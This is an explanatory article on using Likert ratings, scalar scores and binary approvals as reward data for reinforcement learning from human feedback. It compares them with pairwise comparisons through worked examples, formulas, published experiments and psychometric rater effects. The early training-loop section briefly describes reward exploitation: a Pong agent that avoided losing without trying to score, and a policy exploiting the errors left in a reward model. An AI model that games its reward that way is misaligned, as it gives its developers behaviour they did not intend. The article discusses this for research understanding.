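# Absolute ratings, scalar scores and binary approval as reward data

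## Ratings, scores and approvals as training data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it when people can recognise good output, such as a helpful answer or a fair summary, but nobody can write a formula for it. Many of these judgements are comparisons, in which a person sees two outputs to the same prompt and picks the better one. The alternative is absolute feedback, in which a person judges one output on its own. The judgement may be a Likert rating (a choice among a few ordered categories, such as 1 for very bad to 5 for very good), a numeric score such as a grade out of 100, or a binary approval such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

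The word "Likert" causes some confusion because it is used for both ratings and comparisons. A Likert rating concerns a single output. But Lambert notes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that annotators often use a five-point Likert scale running from "A is much better" to "B is much better". That scale records which of two outputs is better and by how much.

### Two prompts and two raters

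An invented example shows how absolute feedback can go wrong. Suppose every answer has a true quality between 1 and 5, which no one observes directly. Prompt P has two answers, of quality 4 and 2, and prompt Q has two, of quality 5 and 4. A strict rater and a lenient rater would score them as follows.

| Answer | True quality | Strict rater | Lenient rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, better answer | 4 | 3 | 5 |
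| P, worse answer | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Q, better answer | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Q, worse answer | 4 | 3 | 5 |

Each rater alone puts P's answers in the right order. But if the strict rater scores P's better answer and the lenient rater scores the worse one, the pooled data contain a 3 for the better answer and a 4 for the worse, which reverses the order. This happens because the raters differ in severity, the tendency to score lower than others for the same quality. The other three ways to assign the raters to the two answers keep the order right, but two of them distort the gap. The true gap is 2 points, which the strict rater reproduces by scoring both answers. The gap shrinks to 1 if the lenient rater scores both, and grows to 4 if the lenient rater scores the better answer and the strict rater scores the worse.

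Prompt Q has a different problem, which is that the lenient rater gives both answers a 5, the top of the scale, so the scores don't record the difference between them. The same rater might still prefer one answer if asked to choose. *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a paper on a dataset of human judgements, makes this point about its own five-point scale, on which two responses can both get a 3 for helpfulness even though one is preferable.

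Approvals have both problems too. If both raters approve every answer they would score 4 or higher, the strict rater approves one of the four answers and the lenient rater approves all four.

### The training loop

The system being trained is called the policy. It assigns a probability to each possible output, which for a language model means every answer it could write to a given prompt. Training generates too many outputs for people to judge, so developers first train a second model, the reward model, to score any output based on a limited number of human judgements. They then train the policy to produce outputs that score highly.

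*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models, using a sequence of steps that became standard. Contractors wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. Labellers then ranked several outputs for each prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. The reward model was a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number. Finally, the policy answered prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable.

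The last two steps can be repeated, with people judging outputs from the newest policy. This is useful because a reward model can be badly wrong about outputs unlike those it learned from. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play video games, and in one test they gathered all the judgements at the start. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, so the same volley went on and on.

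Fresh judgements do not remove every error from the reward model, and a policy that optimises hard enough will exploit the errors that remain. The usual safeguard is a reference model, typically a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting away from it. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, write the resulting objective as

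$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the output, $r$ the reward, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model. The penalty $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's outputs. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to outputs and grows as those probabilities diverge. The coefficient $\tau$ is the weight on this penalty.

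The problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\tau\big).$$

Each output's probability is its probability under the reference model, multiplied by an exponential of the reward and divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one.

The solution shows how bad scores affect a policy. Suppose the reference model can produce only P's two answers, with equal probability, and $\tau$ is 1. If the rewards equal the true qualities of 4 and 2, the best policy gives the better answer about 88% of the time. If the reward model has instead reproduced the reversed scores of 3 and 4, the best policy gives the worse answer about 73% of the time. Raising $\tau$ pulls both figures towards 50%, but the policy based on the reversed scores still favours the worse answer. The size of the gap between scores matters too. If the lenient rater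 had scored the better answer and the strict rater the worse one, the scores would be 5 and 1, and the best policy would give the better answer about 98% of the time, rather than the 88% that the true qualities justify.

### From choices to rewards

A comparison contains no number, so training a reward model on comparisons requires an assumption that links choices to rewards. Nearly everyone starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability of preferring one output to another a logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

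$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

With the true qualities as rewards, people would pick P's better answer 88% of the time, because the gap is 2, and Q's better answer 73% of the time, because the gap is 1. To fit the rewards, developers minimise the average over all comparisons of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

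where $y_w$ is the output that the labeller preferred and $y_l$ the one that lost. When the labeller picks P's better answer the loss is 0.13, and when the labeller picks the worse one it is 2.13. An unexpected choice therefore pulls much harder on the rewards than an expected one.

InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine outputs at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The reward model overfitted when the researchers shuffled these pairs together as separate examples, so they processed all the pairs from one prompt at once. Christiano and colleagues let people declare a tie, which counted as half a vote for each option. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability of a choice never exceeds 95%, however much the predicted rewards differ.

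The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding 10 to the rewards of both of P's answers leaves every predicted choice the same. A constant added to the rewards of all outputs to one prompt is a prompt offset. Comparisons within the prompt cannot reveal it, so developers have to set the zero point by convention. InstructGPT's researchers shifted their reward model so that the labellers' own demonstrations scored zero on average.

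The same cancellation makes it possible to do without a separate reward model. Solving the formula for the best policy for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \tau \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \tau \log Z(x).$$

Direct preference optimisation (Rafailov et al., 2023) puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy directly on comparisons. The term $\tau\log Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. It does not cancel when there is only one answer, so a method that trains a policy directly on approvals has to deal with it some other way.

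Fitting a reward model to absolute feedback is simpler in principle, since each label is already attached to one output. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual losses, which are binary cross-entropy for yes-or-no labels and squared error for scores. Squared error produces a regression reward model. Reward models trained on ratings, approvals or comparisons can all have the same form, taking one output and returning one number.

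### What kind of number a rating is

Squared error treats the distance from 1 to 2 as equal to the distance from 4 to 5. Psychologists have long asked whether ratings can be treated this way. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by which changes to the numbers preserve the scale's meaning.

The mineral hardness scale is ordinal. A higher number means only that the mineral is harder, so any relabelling that keeps the order is just as good. Celsius is an interval scale. Equal differences in degrees are equal differences in temperature, but the zero is a convention. Calling 20°C twice as hot as 10°C is meaningless, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Length is measured on a ratio scale, which has a true zero, so a plank twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimetres.

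A 1 to 5 rating is at least ordinal, but treating it as more than that can change conclusions. If one answer is rated 3 and 3 and another is rated 1 and 4, the first has the higher mean, 3 against 2.5. If the five categories are relabelled 1, 2, 3, 9 and 10, which keeps their order, the second has the higher mean, 5 against 3. Stevens held that, strictly, means and standard deviations should not be used with ordinal scales. He did not want to ban them, because they often lead to useful results, and he attributed the error to unequal steps between categories. Some statisticians reject his classification of scales more broadly. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that its users ignore both the classical criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. For reward data, it is probably sensible to allow averaging while recognizing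 that it assumes roughly equal steps, which may not hold.

Rewards from the Bradley–Terry model are much like temperatures in Celsius. The difference between two rewards determines the odds of choosing one output over the other, but the zero is arbitrary, so an output with reward 4 is not twice as good as one with reward 2. The size of the difference depends on the model's logistic assumption, because a single choice between two outputs shows only which one was preferred.

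### Why comparisons became the default

Researchers had trained agents on both human ratings and human rankings before 2017, when Christiano and colleagues scaled the approach up to deep reinforcement learning using comparisons. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and said which showed better behaviour. The researchers chose comparisons mainly because they had found it "much easier for humans to provide consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores", especially in simulated robotics and in tasks with no built-in score, such as teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip. They reported this from experience and gave no figures.

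Arbital's *Optimizing with comparisons*, a post from Paul Christiano's blog on AI control, argues that a rater asked to score one action in isolation has to know what the system is capable of and what else it could have done. The scores must also be sensitive enough to reward small improvements and consistent enough that noise doesn't swamp them, and these two demands conflict. Christiano expected comparisons to help most early in training, when all the outputs are bad.

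The 2017 paper directly tested scores against comparisons, using a program that knew the true reward in place of a human rater. In one version the program reported which clip was better. In the other it gave each clip's exact total reward, which the reward model learned to predict by squared error. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks. The researchers thought this was likely because the scale of the rewards varied so much, which made the exact totals hard to fit. On the Atari games, where they had clipped the rewards so that little more than the sign remained, neither version won consistently. Because the program made no rating errors, the result is evidence about how hard it is to fit numbers on an uneven scale, and it doesn't test the claim about human consistency.

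Even so, developers continued to prefer comparisons. InstructGPT's labellers rated overall quality from 1 to 7 and gave eleven yes-or-no labels for faults such as hallucination or harmful advice, but the researchers kept these as metadata and trained the reward model on rankings. According to Lambert, developers in 2026 commonly train on rankings and often store ratings alongside them.

### Where absolute feedback is in use now

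Absolute feedback is used mostly when the judge is not a paid annotator comparing two answers. One such judge is another language model applying a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to research a question and write a report, the judge scores the report from 0 to 4 on each criterion. The mean of these scores, weighted by importance, is the largest part of the reward. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) instead has the judge answer yes or no on each criterion and uses the weighted share of yeses as the score. If three criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1 and an answer meets the first and the last, it scores 4/6, or about 0.67.

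Training sometimes turns absolute scores like these into relative ones. The training algorithm in *DEEPRUBRIC* samples a group of reports for each question and rewards each report according to how its score compares with the rest of the group. A judge who was equally harsh on every report for a question would therefore do little harm to training.

Users of finished products also provide reward data. They normally see one answer at a time, and Lambert counts a positive or negative mark on a single response among the most common kinds of feedback that deployed models collect. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on a million conversations with Meta's assistant to predict whether a user would react with a "love" emoji. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains how the company Cursor turns programmers'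 responses to its coding model into rewards without requiring them to press a button, and can release a retrained version as often as every five hours. Other developers train the policy directly on approvals, without a reward model, using unpaired objectives such as Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which need one output and its label at a time.

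## What a score can express that a choice between two answers cannot

A plain comparison of two answers to the same prompt records only their order (which is better). If raters use the scale consistently, scores can also show the preference strength (how much better it is) and the prompt offset (how high one prompt's answers sit as a group compared with answers to other prompts). For example, suppose prompt P's answers score 4 and 2, and prompt Q's score 5 and 4. P's scores give the order of its answers and a gap of 2, and comparing them with Q's scores shows that P's answers are worse on the whole.

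Suppose a reward model scores two answers to prompt P at 7 and 5 when their true qualities are 4 and 2, and correctly scores two answers to prompt Q at 5 and 4. The gap between P's answers is still 2, so comparing them with each other cannot reveal the error. The error matters if a developer wants to keep the best three of the four answers as training data. Using the true qualities, the developer would keep both of Q's answers and P's better one, for an average quality of 4.33. Using the model's scores, the developer would keep P's worse answer (quality 2) instead of Q's worse answer (quality 4), and the average would fall to 3.67.

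The strength of a preference matters when a choice involves risk or a trade-off. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that can take a safe action with mediocre results or a risky one that is usually good and occasionally catastrophic. Everyone may agree on the order of the three outcomes, but whether the risky action is worthwhile depends on how much better or worse each outcome is than the others.

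### Which uses need which information

Many reward functions can fit the same data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose a test for whether this is a problem. A source of data is sufficient for a given use if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in that use. The table applies the test to common uses of a reward model.

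| Use | Order | Strength | Prompt offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best of several answers to one prompt | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Train a policy with a drift penalty | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Train on group-normalised rewards, two answers per group | Needed | Not used | Not used |
| Train on group-normalised rewards, larger groups | Needed | Only relative gaps within a group | Not used |
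| Keep the top fraction of answers across prompts | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Accept every answer above a fixed score | Needed | Needed | Needed |

With a penalty for drifting from the reference model, the best policy gives each output a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\tau)$. Adding an offset $f(x)$ to every reward for a prompt multiplies each of these terms and their sum $Z(x)$ by $\exp(f(x)/\tau)$, so the probabilities stay the same. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt.

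The gap between two rewards does not cancel:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\tau}\right).$$

In the earlier example with P's two answers, a reward model that halved the gap would lower the better answer's probability from 88% to 73%. If it halved the gaps on every prompt, the developer could compensate by halving $\tau$, but no single value of $\tau$ can compensate for a reward model that widens the gaps on some prompts and narrows them on others.

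A real policy also uses the same weights for all prompts, so a change that improves one answer may worsen another. Offsets still do not matter, because they raise the average reward of every policy by the same amount. Strength becomes more important, because it determines which improvements outweigh the harm to other answers.

Some training algorithms discard part of this information. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to a prompt and converts each reward $R_i$ into an advantage, the number that determines how strongly training promotes or suppresses that answer. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, write it as

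$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Subtracting the mean removes the offset, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. Prompt P's rewards of 4 and 2 become +1 and −1, and so do prompt Q's 5 and 4, although P's gap is twice as large. With groups of two, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out, only the sign of the difference survives. Larger groups preserve the relative spacing of their rewards, but the squared advantages always average 1, however large or small the original differences were.

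With binary approvals, losing the offset means that if a checker approves all eight answers to one maths problem and rejects all eight to another, both groups have advantages of zero and the model learns nothing from either. Bay and Yearick calculated from recorded success rates on about 216,000 maths problems that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous.

A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which gives +1 and −1 for P and +0.5 and −0.5 for Q. There is some evidence that this helps when the size of the reward matters. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained language models to forecast events, using rewards that are highest on average when a forecaster reports its true probabilities. Dividing by the standard deviation made the reported probabilities too extreme and worsened the forecasting scores, though the models picked the right outcome about as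 often. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that skipping the division improved both the quality and the variety of answers when the rewards came from a Bradley–Terry-style reward model. Such rewards are noisy, and the division magnifies the noise when a group's rewards are close together. With sparse, noise-free rewards, skipping the division made little difference.

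### An impossibility theorem for comparisons

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) argues that comparisons are the wrong kind of data for choosing between models. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm given only a ranking of the answers to each prompt can always select the best available model.

The argument assumes a developer who has consistent preferences over whole models, including over trade-offs between prompts. Under standard axioms of decision theory, these preferences amount to maximising a sum of rewards over prompts. The argument also assumes that training can reach only a limited set of models, so the developer may be unable to get the best answer to every prompt, and that the data record only which of two answers to a prompt the developer prefers.

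Two prompts, P and Q, are enough for the proof. Suppose model A gives the better answer to P and the worse answer to Q, while model B does the opposite. With the true qualities, A scores 4 + 4 = 8 and B scores 2 + 5 = 7, so A is better. For a second developer, P's worse answer has a quality of 3.5 instead of 2 and everything else is the same, so B scores 8.5 and beats A. Both developers choose the same answer on each prompt, so they produce identical data. Any algorithm given only that data must pick the same model for both developers, and that model will be the wrong one for one of them.

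In Whitfill and Slocum's example, one model fixes a dangerous medical error on the first of three prompts, and another improves spelling and style on the other two. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, but the first is far better if the medical fix is worth 100 and each of the other improvements is worth 0.2.

The theorem is about the worst case and gives no estimate of how often comparisons lead to the wrong model. If one model is at least as good as the others on every prompt, the order of the answers is enough to find it. To show that trade-offs occur in practice, Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out examples while training a model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), and 27% of them ended with a higher loss than at the start. This is suggestive, but poor generalisation could also explain the higher losses.

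### Whether choice frequencies reveal strength

How often people choose one answer over another can also show how strongly they prefer it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if a fraction $p$ of choices favour the first answer, the reward gap is $\log(p/(1-p))$. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons with this kind of noise determine the gaps exactly, whereas error-free comparisons can reveal only the order. Mistakes are informative because people make more of them when two answers are close in reward.

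This is a good objection to the theorem, which treats every choice as error-free, but it depends on the noise having the assumed form. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) stresses that without some assumption about noise, we can't infer anything about preferences from choice frequencies, not even which option a person prefers. Suppose a person perceives option x as 1 point better than option y on 80% of occasions, and y as 9 points better than x on the other 20%. The person chooses x four times out of five, although y is better by 1 point on average.

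Response times can sometimes rule out such cases, because people usually decide faster when the difference is large. In this example, the choices of y would be unusually quick. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that if the less common choice is not much faster than the more common one, the majority choice matches the underlying preference. Kaufmann and colleagues used the same regularity to train reward models, ranking comparisons by response time within groups such as one rater's decisions. On simulated data, their method matched the performance of ordinary Bradley–Terry training using 61–83% of the comparisons. But the simulation had a link between response speed and preference strength built in, so it doesn't establish how useful real response times are.

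Whitfill and Slocum reply more directly that how often people choose an answer measures how reliably they can tell it is better, which is often a poor guide to how much the difference matters. Nearly everyone would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. If 999 people in 1,000 make the expected choice in each case, the Bradley–Terry model assigns both improvements the same score gap of 6.9.

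They add that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of any given pair, so there is no frequency to measure. This argument is less decisive, because a reward model can pool evidence from many similar pairs, though the learned strengths then depend on how the model generalises. Their third argument is that the strengths people reported did not follow the logistic distribution that they say the Bradley–Terry model implies. That seems mistaken, because Bradley–Terry specifies the probability of a choice for a given gap and allows the gaps themselves to have any distribution across pairs.

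### Unequal steps and averaged ratings

If choices don't measure strength of preference well, a developer could subtract one answer's Likert rating from another's. One objection is that the difference means little, because the steps on the scale may be unequal. Whitfill and Slocum reject Likert scales partly because a rating of 1 out of 5 is not one-fifth as good as a rating of 5. Their theory doesn't require such ratios, since adding a constant to the scores doesn't change which policy is chosen. It does require that a step from 1 to 2 be worth as much as a step from 4 to 5, even when the two steps occur on different prompts.

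*The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) examines what happens when researchers rank text-generating systems by their average ratings. It cites a survey in which 31 of 38 papers using Likert scales treated the steps between ratings as equal, and only one justified doing so. Standardising each rater's scores does not make the steps equal, because it only shifts and stretches the whole scale.

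Even a scale with equal steps can rank two systems in the wrong order if raters have to round. Suppose a rater perceives quality precisely but has to round it up to a whole number. System X always produces answers of quality 3.0, which get a 3. System Y produces answers of quality 2.1 and 3.1 equally often, which get a 3 and a 4. Y has the higher average rating, 3.5 against 3, but the lower average quality, 2.6 against 3. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that a reversal like this occurs whenever rounding favours the worse system by more than the true gap in average quality. Rounding adds less than one step to any rating, so it can reverse the order only of systems whose average qualities are less than one step apart. Researchers often compare systems that close, and a continuous scale would avoid the rounding.

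Averaging scores across people requires further assumptions, because on a scale from 0 to 100 one rater may score between 0 and 10 and another between 90 and 100. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a proof that scores can be averaged if raters agree on the best and worst possible outcomes and give them the same two scores. In translation, reference answers might make this possible, but there are no obvious reference answers for a story.

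To test the practical effect, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had 90 crowdworkers read stories by people and by four sizes of GPT-3. The crowdworkers rated each story from 1 to 5 and also estimated the probability that one system was a better writer than another. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky expected five results based on earlier research, such as a preference for each larger model over the next smaller one. The probability estimates confirmed all five, while the ratings confirmed only two.

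This result is only limited evidence against ratings. Average ratings rose with model size, though two of the three increases were not statistically significant. The clearest failure was that human stories received lower ratings than the largest model's stories, when no difference was expected. The alternative method used judgements of whole systems, so the experiment does not show that choices between single answers would have done better. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also acknowledge that the probability that one system is better does not measure how much better it is.

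*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) treats raters' labels for how strongly they prefer one answer to another as ordered categories, without assuming that the steps between them are equal. Whitfill and Slocum instead looked for a scale with equal steps.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum showed labellers two answers to a prompt and asked for the most they would pay to get the better one instead of the worse one. If each extra dollar is worth the same to the labeller, an improvement worth $5 should count as much as five improvements worth $1, wherever they occur. The payments were hypothetical, although Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which stated and actual willingness to pay were fairly similar.

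Five labellers made more than 25,000 of these judgements for a dataset called CardinalPrefs, using prompts and answers from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness and from the public comparison site Chatbot Arena. They reported that giving an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than only choosing the better answer. In one high-value case, a question about common data structures, the worse answer was just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". Some judgements expressed value relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in dollars. On a small set that several people labelled, agreement was about 67%.

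The labels convey strength but no prompt offset, because each one concerns a change from one answer to another. To train on them, Whitfill and Slocum replaced the DPO loss with a squared error:

$$\left(\tau\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)}-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-w\right)^2,$$

where $w$ is the stated value of moving from answer $y$ to answer $y'$. They call the method cardinal DPO, and they compared it with ordinary DPO in three experiments.

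- In a small test, two models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could say which whole model they preferred. Cardinal DPO favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases and DPO in 83%. Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several designs and expanded this one after it gave promising results, which may exaggerate the advantage.
- In a simulation, an existing reward model supplied exact strengths for one method and only the order for the other. Cardinal DPO achieved a 50% higher average reward. This demonstrates the value of strength when there is no error in measuring it.
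- With the human labels, the two methods favoured the preferred answer about equally often on held-out pairs, 51.6% of the time for cardinal DPO and 51.1% for DPO. When the pairs were weighted by willingness to pay, cardinal DPO led by 56.7% to 52.8%. It did worse on pairs that differed mainly in style, at 55.6% against 66.7%.

The last experiment fits the theory's prediction, with better performance on important differences and worse performance on minor ones, but it is weak evidence. Both models were near chance on the unweighted measure, and Whitfill and Slocum give no error bars. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, cardinal DPO won 5.9% of its contests against GPT-4 and DPO won 3.8%. The relative gain is large, but both models did poorly. The results also varied greatly with the weight on the drift penalty. At the highest weight tested, both methods favoured the preferred answer only 34% of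 the time.

### Selecting data across prompts

A developer who wants to keep the best answers from a large pool covering many prompts needs offsets, which willingness to pay does not provide. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested whether training a reward model on each prompt's average rating improves this kind of selection, using HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4.

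Ordinary squared error on a group of answers to one prompt splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}(e_j-\bar e)^2 + (\bar r-\bar h)^2.$$

Here $e_j$ is the reward minus the rating for answer $j$, $\bar e$ is the average of these errors, and $\bar r$ and $\bar h$ are the average reward and rating for the prompt. The first part penalises wrong gaps between answers and the second penalises a wrong offset. For the reward model that gave P's answers 7 and 5 instead of 4 and 2, both errors are 3, so the first part is zero and the second is 9.

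Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained reward models in three ways on the same 5,239 prompts, each with four answers. One version used the full loss, another used the average rating of a randomly assigned prompt in the second part of the loss, and the third omitted that part. Each model then scored the answers to 1,123 new prompts, and the researchers kept the top 30%. The table gives averages over five training runs of the larger, 1.7-billion-parameter model.

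| Target for the prompt's average | Pairs ordered correctly within prompts | Average helpfulness of kept answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct average | 75.3% | 3.345 |
| Another prompt's average | 74.7% | 3.234 |
| None | 76.1% | 3.226 |

The model with no target for the average was the best at ordering answers within prompts but the worst at selecting them across prompts. Random selection would have given an average rating of 2.850, and selection with perfect knowledge of the ratings would have given 3.808. The model trained on correct averages covered 52% of the gap between these two figures, and the model trained without them covered 39%. When a smaller model of 0.6 billion parameters was used, training on correct averages again produced the best selection, and training with no target again produced the highest accuracy within prompts.

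The researchers also took six released reward models and subtracted from each score the model's average score for other answers to the same prompt. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged but reduced the average helpfulness of the kept answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Three of the six models, including the one with the largest reduction, had been trained only on comparisons. Their training objective doesn't determine how high the scores for one prompt are relative to those for another, but the differences they learned were still useful, probably because a network that learns what makes one answer better than another applies the same features across prompts.

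Among matched models trained on answer pairs from the HelpSteer2 dataset, those trained by regression on ratings selected answers that were 0.18 points more helpful than the answers selected by models given Bradley–Terry training.

These gains are in the ratings of the selected answers, and it is unclear whether they produce a better policy. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained models on data selected with and without the subtraction, and both sets of models won 50–51% of judged comparisons against the model they started from. The judges often changed their verdict when the order of the answers was reversed, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

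## How people differ in their use of a rating scale

Scores measure preference strength and prompt offsets only if a 4 from one rater means much the same as a 4 from another. Psychologists have studied failures of this condition since the early twentieth century, mostly in ratings of people, such as soldiers, employees and students. Their terms also apply to AI feedback but need some care. *Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980) reviewed more than 20 articles from three psychology journals and found three ways of measuring leniency and four of measuring halo.

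### A line for each rater

A simple model helps to keep the effects apart. It gives each rater a straight line that turns quality into a score:

$$s_{ij} = a_j + b_j\,q_i + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the score that rater $j$ gives to answer $i$, $q_i$ is the answer's quality, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise that averages zero. The offset $a_j$ is low for a severe rater and high for a lenient one. The slope $b_j$ is the rater's scale spread, so a rater with a slope of 0.5 scores two answers 1 point apart when their qualities differ by 2.

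The strict rater in the earlier example has an offset of −1 and a slope of 1, so every score is one point below the true quality. The lenient rater has an offset of +2 and a slope of 1, with scores capped at 5.

Nobody observes quality directly, so ratings can show that one rater is stricter than another, but not which of them is right. If every slope is 1, raising all the qualities by a point and lowering all the offsets by a point leaves every score the same. Most of the articles that Saal and colleagues reviewed measured leniency by comparing the average rating with the midpoint of the scale. This assumes that average performance falls at the midpoint, but an average of 4.2 out of 5 could come from lenient raters or from good answers.

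### The effects and their neighbours

The table shows how the main rater effects would change the model.

| Effect | What the rater does | Change to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Severity or leniency | Scores lower or higher than others for the same quality | Lower or higher offset |
| Narrow or wide scale spread | Puts scores close together or far apart for a given difference in quality | Lower or higher slope |
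| Central tendency | Keeps scores near the midpoint | Lower slope, with the line pivoting on the midpoint |
| Extreme responding | Favours the ends of the scale | Steep slope near the midpoint, flat beyond it |
| Acquiescence | Agrees with statements whatever their content | Higher offset for favourable statements, lower for unfavourable ones |
| Halo | Lets an overall impression colour the scores for separate attributes | Noise shared by all the attributes of one answer |
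| Randomness | Scores the same quality inconsistently | More noise |
| Drift | Changes standards or consistency over time | Offset, slope or noise varies with time |
| Anchoring on the previous item | Moves a score towards or away from the last one | Extra term for the last score |

*Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (2003) adds differential severity, in which a rater is stricter in some conditions than in others.

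Central tendency can look like leniency, because the offset is the score for a quality of zero. Suppose a rater halves every answer's distance from 3, the midpoint. An answer of quality 5 gets a 4 and an answer of quality 1 gets a 2, so the line is $1.5 + 0.5q$. This rater is severe on good answers and lenient only on bad ones, but the positive offset makes them look lenient overall. Measuring quality from the midpoint avoids the confusion, because the line becomes $3 + 0.5(q-3)$ and its offset of 3 is the same as that of a rater with no bias.

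Saal and colleagues also separate central tendency from restriction of range, in which ratings cluster anywhere on the scale. A rater who gives only 4s and 5s has a restricted range but no central tendency. Extreme responding is the opposite of central tendency, and it differs from a wide scale spread in how the rater treats moderate cases. A rater with a slope of 2 around the midpoint rates an answer of quality 3.5 as a 4, whereas an extreme responder might give a 5 to anything above 3.

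A rater's strictness can be a poor guide to how much they favor the middle categories. *Measuring Rater Centrality Effects in Writing Assessment* (Eckes and Jin, 2021) estimated both tendencies for raters of writing tests used in university admissions in Germany. The two were moderately correlated in one set of ratings and uncorrelated in the other.

Acquiescence is indistinguishable from leniency if every question is favourable, such as "Is this answer helpful?" They differ on an unfavourable question, such as "Does this answer contain a serious error?", where a lenient rater tends to say no and an acquiescent rater tends to say yes. A single thumbs-up button can't distinguish them because it has no unfavourable question.

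Halo can appear only when raters score at least two attributes. Thorndike described it in 1920 as a tendency to think of a person as generally good or generally inferior, which makes ratings of supposedly different qualities rise and fall together. Ratings can also move together because the qualities really are related. *A mixture Rasch facets model for rater's illusory halo effects* calls this true halo, and uses illusory halo for the kind that comes from rater bias. For example, an answer that misunderstands the question is likely to be both incorrect and unhelpful, so low scores on both attributes are not evidence of bias.

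Saal and colleagues also report Nisbett and Wilson's distinction between a weak and a strong form of halo. In the weak form, an overall impression fills in for missing information. For example, a rater who can't check a medical claim may guess that it is correct because it is clearly written. In the strong form, the impression changes a judgement that the rater had enough information to make independently. Only an experiment can demonstrate the strong form, such as one that gives raters the same facts in good and bad prose.

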